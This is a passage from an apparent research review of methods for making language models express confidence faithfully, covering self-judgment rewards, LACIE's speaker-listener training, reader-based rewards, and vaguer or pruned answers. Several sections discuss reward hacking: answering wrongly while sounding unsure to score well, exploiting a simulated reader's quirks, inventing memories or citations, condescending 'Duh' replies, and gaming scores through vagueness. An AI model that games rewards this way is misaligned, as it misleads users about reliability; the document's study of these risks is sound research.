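Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first has a stated confidence of 0.90 and an internal confidence of 0.85, and the second has a stated confidence of 0.50 and an internal confidence of 0.80. The answer's faithfulness reward is 0.954, which gives it a lead of 0.054 if the group average is 0.90. Only the first sentence's stated confidence is close enough to its internal confidence, so the correct self-judgment is 0.5. The lead would be multiplied by 1.99 if the model answered 0.6, and by 1.75 if it answered 1.0.

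The feedback acts only on answers that are already good, because a model given a separate reward for accurate self-judgment could earn it by stating its confidence badly and correctly predicting that it had done so.

A separate stage turns the numbers into words. Liu and colleagues sorted hedges into bands 5 percentage points wide, using the average meaning people gave them in two surveys. A commercial model then rewrites the answer, using a description of the audience and, for each sentence, up to 20 hedges from the right band. Because this stage is separate, the developer can change the style without repeating the training. It also helps keep the hedges varied, since reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few outputs. But using average meanings ignores how much readers disagree about what a hedge means.

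### Results on ten tasks

The researchers chose 2,000 training questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about topics such as films and birthplaces. Half were the questions on which the model rated the match between its wording and its confidence highest, and half were those on which it rated the match lowest. The researchers then tested the model on ten tasks, including competition mathematics, science exams and unanswerable questions. The table gives average cMFG* and accuracy.

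| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: cMFG* | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With self-judgment, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With self-judgment, as words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

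This was the best match for both models, with no loss of accuracy, and it weakened very little when the numbers were converted to words. Two smaller Qwen models gave similar results. The headline gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, where the ordinary version failed. The gain was about 9% for the other three models. Part of the gain may also come from giving extra weight to above-average answers, since no variant used a fixed multiplier in place of the self-judgment.

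The improvement over the original Llama model is less certain than it appears in the table. The original model's scores on the ten tasks are identical to those in the 2025 *MetaFaith* experiments, which used the older cMFG and the best simple prompt for each task, so the original and trained models may not have been scored in the same way. On the older cMFG, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.82, and that improvement doesn't depend on this possible difference in scoring.

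Some of what Liu and colleagues present as transfer from a single question set to nine others is practice on the same kinds of questions. The examples in step 1 came from all ten tasks and included confidence scores based on agreement between samples. Without that step, Llama still scored about 0.8, but Qwen3-8B averaged only about 0.69.

Three graduate students who work with language models compared the method with FUT on 120 examples. Each example described the user, such as an undergraduate revising for an exam, and showed three answers from each system. With ties counted as half a win, the method won 98% of comparisons on diversity, 98% on naturalness, 95% on helpfulness and 96% on suitability for the context. The students agreed closely with one another.

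This is strong evidence that the rewritten answers read better than FUT's templates. Much of the improvement may come from the commercial model that rewrote them, since FUT's answers had no such editing. The students also didn't try to tell right answers from wrong ones. The study's Brier scores don't show whether the wording would have helped them do so, because the scores compare correctness with the model's internal confidence, not its wording. If the model repeats a misconception in every sample, the main reward still favors confident wording.

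### How failures show up

The usual scores don't penalise a model for repeating the same hedge everywhere, though the repetition is easy to see in a handful of answers. Liu and colleagues found repetitive hedges and sentence structures in FUT's answers, especially the long ones. Counting the distinct hedges will reveal this repetition, but not whether the hedges fall mainly on wrong answers.

Stated confidence bunched in a narrow band is harder to detect. cMFG* covers only the range of internal confidence that the model has, so that it doesn't penalise a model that is never very unsure. If that range runs evenly from 0.4 to 1, a model that expressed 70% confidence in everything would score 0.85, as high as the best average in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their trained models don't seem to have done this on PopQA, where stated confidence followed internal confidence across the whole range.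 But a developer should plot stated confidence against internal confidence for each subject before trusting the score.

The choice of training questions can cause a milder form of bunching. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama only on questions where it rated its wording as a good match for its internal confidence, it became overconfident on answers with low internal confidence. Training only on questions where it rated the match as poor made it underconfident on answers with high internal confidence, so they used an equal mix of both kinds of question.

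A better confidence score can come with lower accuracy. In one variant, Liu and colleagues increased the multiplier in step 5 from 1 + *Z* to 2 + *Z*. Llama's cMFG* was 0.76, still well above the scores for MetaFaith and FUT, but its accuracy was 22%, compared with 31% before any training. Accuracy also needs to be broken down by difficulty because, as Tan and colleagues' results show, a model may be giving up only on hard questions.

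An average can also hide poor transfer. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-8B a score of 0.75 on PopQA, but 0.20 on a test of spotting false answers. Llama's failure was less obvious. After training on PopQA without the self-judgment step, Llama's faithfulness on general exam questions was 0.98 on the answers where its internal confidence was highest, but only 0.59 on those where it was lowest, which most needed a hedge.

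### Should a chatbot hedge like a person?

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that chatbots should learn from how people communicate doubt and adapt to the person they are talking to. The best reason to learn from people is that they often explain what they are unsure about. Liu and colleagues' Llama model did this when asked about the soil in deciduous forests. It described the soil as nutrient-rich but added that it couldn't confidently name the soil order. That answer is more helpful than "I'm 60% sure" because it shows the reader what to look up.

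Other human habits are less useful. In another answer, the same model wrote that it could "vaguely recall" a film's producer and "wouldn't stake much on that". A model can't stake anything, and such phrases may make it seem more like a person without making its doubts easier to interpret. First-person hedges may also lower trust in the assistant as a whole, as they seemed to in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

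The more phrases a chatbot uses for 60% confidence, the less chance readers have to learn what any of them means. A developer could keep a small set of hedges with consistent meanings and let the model vary its explanations of why an answer is uncertain. Hedging customs also differ between cultures, so a set based on one group's ratings may mislead another. A separate rewriting stage makes it easy to replace the set, but the developer first needs ratings from the people who will read the answers.

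## Training the whole answer against a simulated reader

Rewards on stated confidence, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score only the number a model gives. A model could write four assured paragraphs with exact figures and a reference, then state 40% confidence, and only the 40% would affect that part of its reward. A developer can instead base the reward on how confident a reader is after reading the whole answer. The reward could be the reader's Brier score with its sign reversed, −(*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reader's confidence that the answer is right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Anything that makes the reader more confident, such as an assured tone, an extra paragraph or a bulleted list, then raises the reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The developer doesn't have to identify these cues in advance.

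As in evaluation, a language model plays the reader.

### LACIE: rewarding tone and detail in short answers

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, made their training data from a game in which a "speaker" model answers trivia questions and a "listener" model accepts or rejects the answers:

1. The speaker, Mistral-7B, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 questions. Its instructions ask for one or two sentences that reflect how confident it is and why.
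2. A model extracts the short final answer from each response, and a program compares it with the reference answers.
3. The program replaces the final answer in the text with a placeholder.
4. The listener, also Mistral-7B, reads the masked response. Its instructions are to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept answers that sound confident. A probability of acceptance above the median, 0.66, counts as acceptance.
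5. The researchers pair responses to the same question and mark the better one, using the ranking below.
6. They train the speaker directly on these pairs, without a reward model.

The ranking is

correct and accepted = wrong and rejected > correct but rejected > wrong but accepted

Masking the answers matters because a listener that could see them accepted most responses when the speaker was the same model. Later work found a similar bias towards a model's own answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), models gave their own wrong answers 4.4 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, and about as much as the correct answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it comes from them than when it comes from the user.

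The ranking is cautious in treating an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome, but it also places a rejected wrong answer above a rejected right one. A fifth of the 13,785 training pairs reflected that preference. A model can therefore get top marks by deliberately answering wrongly and sounding unsure, as it can under the Brier penalty alone. Fein and colleagues' order for reward models, which puts hedged right answers above hedged wrong ones, would remove this incentive. The trained models don't seem to have exploited it, since the answers they gave were right about as often as before, or slightly more often.

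The researchers trained three models, all long superseded, and tested them on 1,000 new trivia questions with the same listener. The table gives the AUC of the listener's confidence and the share of questions each model did not answer.

| Model | AUC, before | AUC, trained on correctness only | AUC, LACIE | No answer, before | No answer, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1% | 25% |
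| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 13% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 2% | 5% |

For the first three models, AUC rose by an average of 0.207, and LACIE beat training on correctness alone by 0.133. But some of this gain may come from the models saying "I don't know" much more often. The researchers left such replies out of their calibration error but mention no such exclusion for AUC. If each one counted as a wrong answer and the listener trusted it less than every right answer, Mistral's remaining answers would need an AUC of only 0.52 to produce the overall 0.74. The chat version of Llama 3 70B is a better test of wording because it rarely declined to answer before or after training, and its AUC rose by 0.09.

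Declining was also imprecise, because it withheld many correct answers. The original Llama 3 70B had correctly answered 47% of the questions that the trained version declined, compared with 64% of the rest. Hedging would have kept those answers available.

### LACIE with human readers

Five people then judged Mistral's answers to 100 trivia questions, half of which the original model had answered correctly. They saw answers from before and after training, and the researchers excluded any question whose answer the person already knew.

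| | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, a statistically significant fall, and almost as many right ones. But the test was small, and the results don't show how many of the rejected answers were plain "I don't know" replies. The researchers also admitted only people who had scored full marks on a pilot that required them to accept confident answers and reject unsure ones, so these readers were likely to respond to tone much as the listener did.

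Training changed more than the model's hedging. When the researchers coded 100 answers by hand, they found more detail in the trained model's right answers and more hedging in its wrong ones. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the model replied "December", gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh." When it wrongly answered that a song had promoted a Batman film, it said it wasn't too sure.

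Training on trivia with LACIE also made Mistral more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model rated 55% of its answers truthful after LACIE, compared with 27% before and 39% after training on correctness alone. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%, partly because "I don't know" counts as truthful but not as informative.

### Scoring a paragraph by the forecasts it supports

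LACIE's listener makes one decision about one short answer. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, worked with whole paragraphs. Their reader sees a paragraph and then a question on its subject, and divides its belief among the possible answers. The reward is

reward = ln *f*(correct answer)

where *f* is the probability that the reader gives to an answer after reading the paragraph.

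One test prompt asked for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. The trained model gave *Treasure Island*, the right answer, a 75% chance and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%. If a reader adopted those probabilities, the model's reward would be ln 0.75, or −0.29. If *Oz* had been right, the reward would have been −1.90. A paragraph that flatly named the wrong book would receive about −9.2, the lowest reward allowed.

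The logarithm, like the Brier score, gives the best average reward when the reader's probabilities match the truth, but training with them can produce different models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five scoring rules of this kind to train models that forecast real events. The logarithm produced the lowest calibration error and the Brier score produced the highest AUC, though the differences in AUC were small.

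Band and colleagues justify the method by its effect on decisions. Suppose a reader loses 1 point for acting on a wrong answer, nothing for acting on a right one, and 0.3 points for not acting. The best policy is to act when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right. If the reader's confidence is calibrated, using 70% confidence as the cut-off does at least as well on average as any other.

Training the model, Llama 2 7B, had three stages:

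1. An earlier version of the model wrote eight paragraphs on each subject. Claude 2 merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on about 10,000 of these summaries.
2. Claude 2 read paragraphs from the fine-tuned model, listed the possible answers to a question and gave each a probability. The researchers trained two smaller models to imitate these steps, which gave them a cheap reader.
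3. Reinforcement learning adjusted Llama to increase the reward from the cheap reader.

The comparison model in the table was trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, with no reward for expressing confidence. People read the paragraphs on trivia, and Claude 2 read those on science exams and biomedicine.

| Training | Accuracy, trivia | ECE, trivia | ECE, science exams | ECE, biomedicine |
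|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.439 | 0.620 |
| Summaries with confidence statements | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.313 | 0.389 |
| Summaries, then the reader's reward | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.213 | 0.342 |

Calibration improved greatly with no loss of accuracy, even on subjects outside the training questions. Most of the improvement on trivia and biomedicine came from imitating the summaries, and about a sixth came from the reader's reward. On the science exams, the reward accounted for 44% of the improvement.

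The human results show that people could extract the right probabilities from the text, but not that they would believe them. The readers could see the correct answer, because they also had to mark whether the paragraph's main answer matched it. The researchers told them to take the text literally and ignore what they knew. They gave the comparison model's plain text almost complete confidence, which is why that model's ECE equals its error rate. Ordinary readers are more sceptical, so they would probably gain less. The researchers also dropped five of their fifteen readers, mainly for disagreeing too often with Claude.

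The model kept writing percentages in sentence after sentence, as it had learned to do from the summaries, although the reward in principle covers every cue in the paragraph. Each training paragraph was also scored on only one question, so its other claims were not scored directly. The model still used percentages in biographies, where ECE across all claims fell from 0.601 to 0.266. Accuracy on biographies rose from 40% to 47%, which the researchers attribute to vaguer claims.

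### Has anyone trained length or layout?

LACIE's instructions limited answers to one or two sentences, and Band and colleagues always asked for a paragraph, so neither experiment gave the model much freedom over length or layout. No method published since appears to train models to match an answer's length or layout to its reliability.

Several later methods reward an answer by its effect on a second model, but they don't reward calibration. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), a model explains which of two images people would prefer. A second, frozen model, the listener, reads the explanation without the final choice, and the first model earns a bonus for any probability above 0.5 that the listener gives to the right image. The bonus improved accuracy, but it is zero whether the explanation leaves the listener undecided or convinces it of the wrong image,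 so a model that is probably wrong gains nothing from this bonus by sounding unsure.

*From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) is closer to Band and colleagues' method. It scores a long text by the share of related questions that a reader model answers correctly from it. But if the reader has to name one answer, "probably G12C" and "certainly G12C" get the same reward.

Yeh and colleagues' rewriting system is the nearest successor in purpose. It targets the confidence readers perceive but changes only the hedges. Methods for making long answers accurate also control length, but for other reasons. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises excessive length whether or not the answer is reliable. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) leaves out doubtful claims, which can shorten an answer as a side effect.

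A simple calculation suggests that training might teach a model to explain only the answers it is likely to have right. Suppose readers give an answer 75% confidence with a full explanation and 60% without one. Under the reward −(*r* − *y*)², a right answer earns −0.06 with the explanation and −0.16 without it, while a wrong one earns −0.56 and −0.36. The model gets the highest expected reward by explaining only when its chance of being right is above 67.5%, halfway between the two levels of confidence. Length would become a valid cue to reliability, but readers would get no explanation for the doubtful answers, which they most need to check. A developer would probably do better to keep the explanation and make its tone more tentative.

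### Does the simulated reader respond as people do?

If the simulated reader weighs a cue differently than people do, training will fit the answers to that reader, and people will trust them too much or too little. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared how 19 language models and people interpret 11 expressions of probability. The models' interpretations were broadly similar to people's, but the models rated the expressions as more probable. A chatbot trained with such a reader would learn to choose words that are too weak. If the simulated reader takes "likely" to mean 80% and people take it to mean 70%, the chatbot will use the word for answers that are right 80% of the time, and people will trust those answers too little.

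Simulated readers also disagree with one another less than people do. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) found that language models' interpretations in a communication game were generally more concentrated than people's. A hedge that people interpret in very different ways could therefore look unambiguous in training. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that when models imitate people deciding whom to trust with a loan or with babysitting, their judgments are more extreme and more consistent than people's.

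Simulated readers can respond more strongly than people to some cues and less strongly to others. Hou and colleagues' model judges gave more weight to varied citations than researchers did, whereas *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels bias people's judgments of fallacies more than models'. Language models also seem to overestimate how rational people are, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. A developer can't correct all these errors by adding or subtracting a fixed amount of confidence.

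Band and colleagues report that, on paragraphs from their final model, people's confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with Claude's. On a small sample that two people had rated, the correlation between them was 0.89. Claude therefore missed something that people agreed on, even though most of the confidence statements were percentages and the readers who agreed least had been excluded.

The best response to this objection is to train the simulated reader on people's ratings. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides suitable data on hedging. A model wrote answers at five levels of confidence, from assured to refusing to answer, and people rated them. A simulated reader that judges whole answers would need similar ratings of answers that also vary in length, layout and citations.

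*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for writing replies that a judge can't distinguish from a particular user's. A language model rated these replies as more human-like than those produced by other training. But a simulator could write like a person and still trust a bulleted list less than that person would.

A reader's trust in an answer also depends on the assistant's earlier answers. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant that adapted to the user's current level of trust reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The researchers could observe that level directly, and they found it hard to predict from the conversation with simple rules. The simulated readers in LACIE and in Band and colleagues' experiment judge each answer on its own, so they can't represent someone whom the assistant misled earlier in the conversation.

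### Can the model exploit the reader?

Even a reader that resembles people at the start can become a bad guide, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. The reader that Band and colleagues used in training assigned a probability to each answer separately, so the probabilities could add up to more than 1. A paragraph that led it to give 0.9 to each of three answers would score ln 0.9, or about −0.11, whichever answer was right. The researchers therefore subtracted 5 points for each unit by which the total differed from 1, so that paragraph would lose 8.5 points. They also penalised the model for drifting from its starting point and used the original Claude reader to choose among the five versions with the highest rewards.

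*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training agents to complete tasks for a simulated user. When the user's replies hardly varied, the agent's reward rose but its task performance eventually fell, because it had learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from that simulator. A user with more varied replies largely prevented this. Similarly, a simulated reader could be varied by changing its model and instructions, which might also restore some of the disagreement found among people.

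Another defence is to keep retraining the simulated reader. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trained models to sound like real users. Rewards from a fixed classifier or a prompted judge made the models sound less natural than no such reward, but a classifier retrained throughout on the model's latest output improved them. A chatbot developer could similarly collect human ratings of the chatbot's current answers every few hundred steps and use them to update the reader. That is expensive, but a few hundred human ratings per round is far fewer than the total number of ratings used in training.

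LACIE avoids part of the problem because its listener scores a fixed set of responses once, so the speaker can't probe it repeatedly for weaknesses. But the same listener produced all the AUC figures above, so we can't tell from them whether the speaker had learned that listener's quirks. A developer should test with a reader that took no part in training, and then with people.

### Learning whatever readers already trust

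A reader-based reward makes the cues that readers trust more common in right answers, even if those cues don't deserve trust. Before training, Mistral supported its answer about Pearl Harbor by claiming to remember reading about the attack in school. LACIE grades only the final answer, so if the listener finds such a story convincing, training favours it whenever the answer is right. The same could happen with an invented reference. Readers would then accept more right answers but also believe more invented details.

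The developer can reduce this by grading the supporting claims too. In Band and colleagues' framework, that would mean asking the simulated reader several questions about each paragraph, including some about its details. The developer also needs to check citations separately against their sources and penalize those that fail enough to outweigh any gain in the reader's confidence. It is better to rule out some cues altogether, such as claims to personal memories, because they are false whether or not the answer is right.

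Training needs a similar constraint on rudeness. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that their model often stressed how easy or obvious a question was, which might annoy people even as it persuades them. A person who didn't know the answer might also hesitate to question a reply that ended in "Duh", so the cue could do the most harm when the model was confident but wrong. The researchers leave training for both politeness and calibration to future work.

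## Matching detail and specificity to what the model knows

A chatbot can make an unreliable claim less exact or leave it out, instead of keeping the claim as it is and adding a hedge. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for his date of birth, its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The correct date is December 1, 1958, so "1958" alone would have been right. A hedge such as "Probably March 22, 1958" would not have shown the reader which part to doubt.

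### Choosing a level for one date

Suppose a system samples 20 answers about Bils. Six give the same full date, 16 give some date in 1958, and 19 give some date in the 1950s. If these shares are good estimates of reliability, the full date is about 30% likely to be right, the year 80% and the decade 95%. A developer who wants every answer to be at least 75% likely to be right would have the chatbot say "1958". If the developer required 90%, the chatbot would say "the 1950s", and at 99% it would say "I don't know".

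A required accuracy ignores how much each answer is worth. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, value a date by how far it narrows down a span of 1,000 years:

value = log(1,000 / width in years) / log(365,000)

A wrong answer loses 1 point and no answer scores 0. The table applies these values to the example, with and without the penalty.

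| Answer | Confidence | Value if right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 30% | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 1958 | 80% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| The 1950s | 95% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty changes the best answer from the year to the decade. It also means that vaguer answers must be more likely to be right to be worth giving, because they risk the same loss for less information. A full date beats "I don't know" when it is more than 50% likely to be right, a year when it is more than 65% likely, and a decade when it is more than 74% likely. These values suit a reader with a general interest in Bils, but "1958" would be useless to someone filling in a form that asks for a full date.

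### Combining samples, or training the model to do it

Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England for an actress's birthplace. They also tested a method that samples several answers and asks a model what they have in common. With ordinary answers, a medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 was wrong 50% of the time. Combining samples reduced this to about 36%, and so did telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. But the instruction left about 20% of questions unanswered. Combining samples left only 7% unanswered and gave right but less exact answers to another 20%. On these figures, combining samples also reduced the share of answers that were right at the most exact level from about 45% to 37%.

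Some of the coarse answers may be lucky guesses. As the researchers point out, a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name but would be much less likely to guess the right city.

Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose the level themselves, so that they need only one answer in use. For each question about a famous person's birth or death, they sampled 20 answers and found the most exact value that at least 16 supported. For Bils in the example above, that would be 1958. They then fine-tuned the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if the samples shared none. The table shows the results for dates, alongside a simple rule that cuts every date to the same level. (The researchers chose that level, the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others, because it scored best on the test questions.)

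| Model | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: simple rule | Score: before | Score: trained | Score: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% | 56% | 87% | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 70% | 75% | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% | 70% | 84% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 63% | 83% | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The simple rule gives the highest accuracy for every model, but it discards all the full dates that the model had right. On the score, which counts that loss, training did better for Ministral and Qwen, but the rule did better for Gemma, the largest model. The benefit of training also depends on the penalty for errors. On questions about places, training lowered the scores of all four models when there was no penalty.

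### A guarantee from graded questions

The example assumed that 80% agreement means an 80% chance of being right, which is often false. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, avoids this assumption by setting the threshold from graded answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to language models. For birth dates and a target of 90%, it would work like this:

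1. Collect the model's answers about 99 people whose birth dates are known, with its confidence at each level.
2. For each person, find the lowest confidence threshold that leads to a right answer and continues to do so if raised. For Bils this is just above 30%, which rules out the wrong full date.
3. Sort the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. For each new person, give the most exact answer whose confidence reaches that threshold. If it is 82%, a person with the same confidence levels as Bils gets "the 1950s".

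The new person also has a lowest safe threshold, which nobody knows. It is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. In general, with *n* graded questions and an allowed error rate *α*, the developer takes the threshold in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and

P(answer is right) ≥ 1 − *α*

This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, although poor confidence estimates make the answers vaguer. The main condition is that the graded and new questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee is also an average, so a system could meet a 90% target by being right 98% of the time about famous people and 70% about obscure ones. A system can also meet any target by always answering "I don't know", since that is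 never wrong.

Both weaknesses matter in practice. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy could fall below the target when they set thresholds for open models using graded claims from GPT-4, most of all in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the graded set brought accuracy back to the target but left many more answers empty. They recommend reporting how many answers still contain any claims and whether those claims are enough to answer the question.

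### Deleting or loosening claims in long answers

Mohri and Hashimoto tested a version for paragraphs that splits an answer into claims and deletes those below the threshold. An answer counts as right only if every remaining claim is right. This standard is demanding because a paragraph of 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. For GPT-4's biographies, deleting around half the claims raised the share of error-free answers from under a third to about 80%. On search-engine questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

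The deletions can be wasteful. GPT-4 gave a full birth date for the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, and the method removed the whole date, including the year. Removing a step from a chain of reasoning can also leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) selects claims that are coherent together as well as factual.

Conformal linguistic calibration makes claims less specific instead. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question, started from the most common one, and gradually added the answers closest to it in meaning. At each stage, GPT-4o wrote a claim that covered all the answers so far. The researchers then used graded questions to set how many samples a claim had to cover. The method guarantees that, with high probability, the average error rate stays below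 a chosen limit. Accuracy on new questions from two datasets stayed within the guaranteed range.

The researchers report that a small Llama model became more accurate than GPT-4o on hard factual questions in this way. But the small model could give vaguer answers, so its higher accuracy doesn't mean it knew more. Loosening a claim can also leave it nearly empty. At one confidence level, a model they trained to loosen claims changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to say that he was born "in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate.

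Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, compared making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them. Their system asks the model how confident it is in each claim, has it write increasingly vague versions of the doubtful ones, and keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above a threshold. They scored a claim as more informative the fewer people or things it could describe, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

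Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and the amount of information kept, so the researchers plotted one against the other and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Averaged over five models, the area was 21% smaller with loosening than with deletion on biographies, and 13% smaller on questions about other subjects. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 36% and 11%. Loosening also had a lower error rate than asking the model to revise its own answer, by 11 percentage points on biographies and 4 on the other questions, when both kept the same amount of information.

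### Training a model to leave out doubtful claims

All this rewriting takes time. *Only Say What You Know* describes calibration-aware generation, which trains a reasoning model to filter its own answer as it writes. A checker searches the web for support for each step of the model's reasoning and labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or weakening whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers, after which it labels its own steps without a search. Smaller models also learn from a larger one in a second stage of training.

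The main alternative is reinforcement learning that rewards factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. On its own, that reward encourages very short answers. An answer with two correct claims and no errors has a precision of 100%, while one with eight correct claims and two errors has 80%. VeriScore, the measure in the table, therefore combines precision with the number of correct claims, up to the number expected for the subject. If that number is ten, the longer answer scores 80 and the shorter one 33. One of the two reinforcement learning methods used VeriScore as its reward, and the other used a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved evidence.

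| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, yes or no | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Calibration-aware, both stages | 66.1 | 70.6 | – | – |

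Calibration-aware generation beat the better reinforcement learning method by 3 to 4 points on every model, even without the second stage. Some of that lead may come from GPT-5's editing and from using VeriScore to label the training data as well as to score the results.

The Qwen models' final answers also became 56% to 63% shorter. It's unclear from the scores how much useful content was lost, because VeriScore gives no credit for correct claims beyond the expected number. It also gives "born in the 1950s" as much credit as a full date, so a model could raise its score by being vague. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness alone can make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting both how much specificity an answer keeps and how much of the answer is supported.

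### How an accurate answer can still mislead

Suppose one chatbot says that Bils was born on March 22, 1958, and another says "the 1950s". The vaguer answer is much more likely to be right, but the exact date looks like something that was checked. A range can seem evasive next to an exact figure, and a short answer can seem unhelpful. Experiments have not yet isolated how much an exact figure adds to trust, but since readers trust longer and more detailed answers more, they may well prefer the less reliable answer.

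The same problem can arise within one chatbot. If it loosens each claim until that claim is about 90% likely to be right, its exact and vague claims become about equally reliable. Readers who trust exact claims more will then undervalue the vague ones. That is less dangerous than believing a wrong date, but it could lead them to prefer a chatbot that guesses. Goren and colleagues report that human and model judges generally preferred loosened answers to the originals, which is encouraging, although a judge can prefer an answer without correctly assessing its reliability.

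Readers also can't see what a system has deleted. The missing birth date in Valpy's biography does little harm, but if a list of a drug's side effects omits one, a reader may assume that the drug doesn't cause it. A system that deletes items from such a list should at least say that the list may be incomplete.

### When to omit, loosen or hedge

Making a claim less specific works best when a slightly vaguer version is much more likely to be right and still answers the question. In a 2023 demonstration, Google's Bard chatbot wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Goren and colleagues note that the sentence would have been true and still informative without the claim to be first.

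Many answers stop being useful when they are made vaguer. If someone asks who wrote the novel *The Golden Gate*, "a Scottish novelist" is of little use, whereas "possibly Alistair MacLean" gives them a name to look up. A yes-or-no answer can't be made vaguer, so a model that is unsure has to hedge or say "I don't know". How much detail is needed also depends on the reader's purpose. "A mutated form of KRAS" may be enough for a patient who wants to know roughly what sotorasib targets, but not for a doctor who has to match the drug to a particular mutation.

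A chatbot can leave out details that the reader didn't ask for and won't miss, such as a birth date in an answer about a journalist's career. If the reader did ask, the chatbot should say what it doesn't know.

A chatbot can also make a claim less specific and hedge it, as in "Bils was born in 1958, but I'm not sure of the exact date." This keeps the reliable part, shows which part is uncertain, and explains why the answer is less exact than expected. It is probably the best default for dates and figures. Ellinger and Groh suggest combining the two approaches in future work, but their experiments didn't test the combination.

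### When to say "I don't know"

"I don't know" is the least specific answer, since it is compatible with every possible date, so a chatbot should usually consider a vaguer answer, such as the year alone, before saying it. A chatbot that has to choose between a full date and silence will say nothing about Bils, even though it has good evidence for the year.

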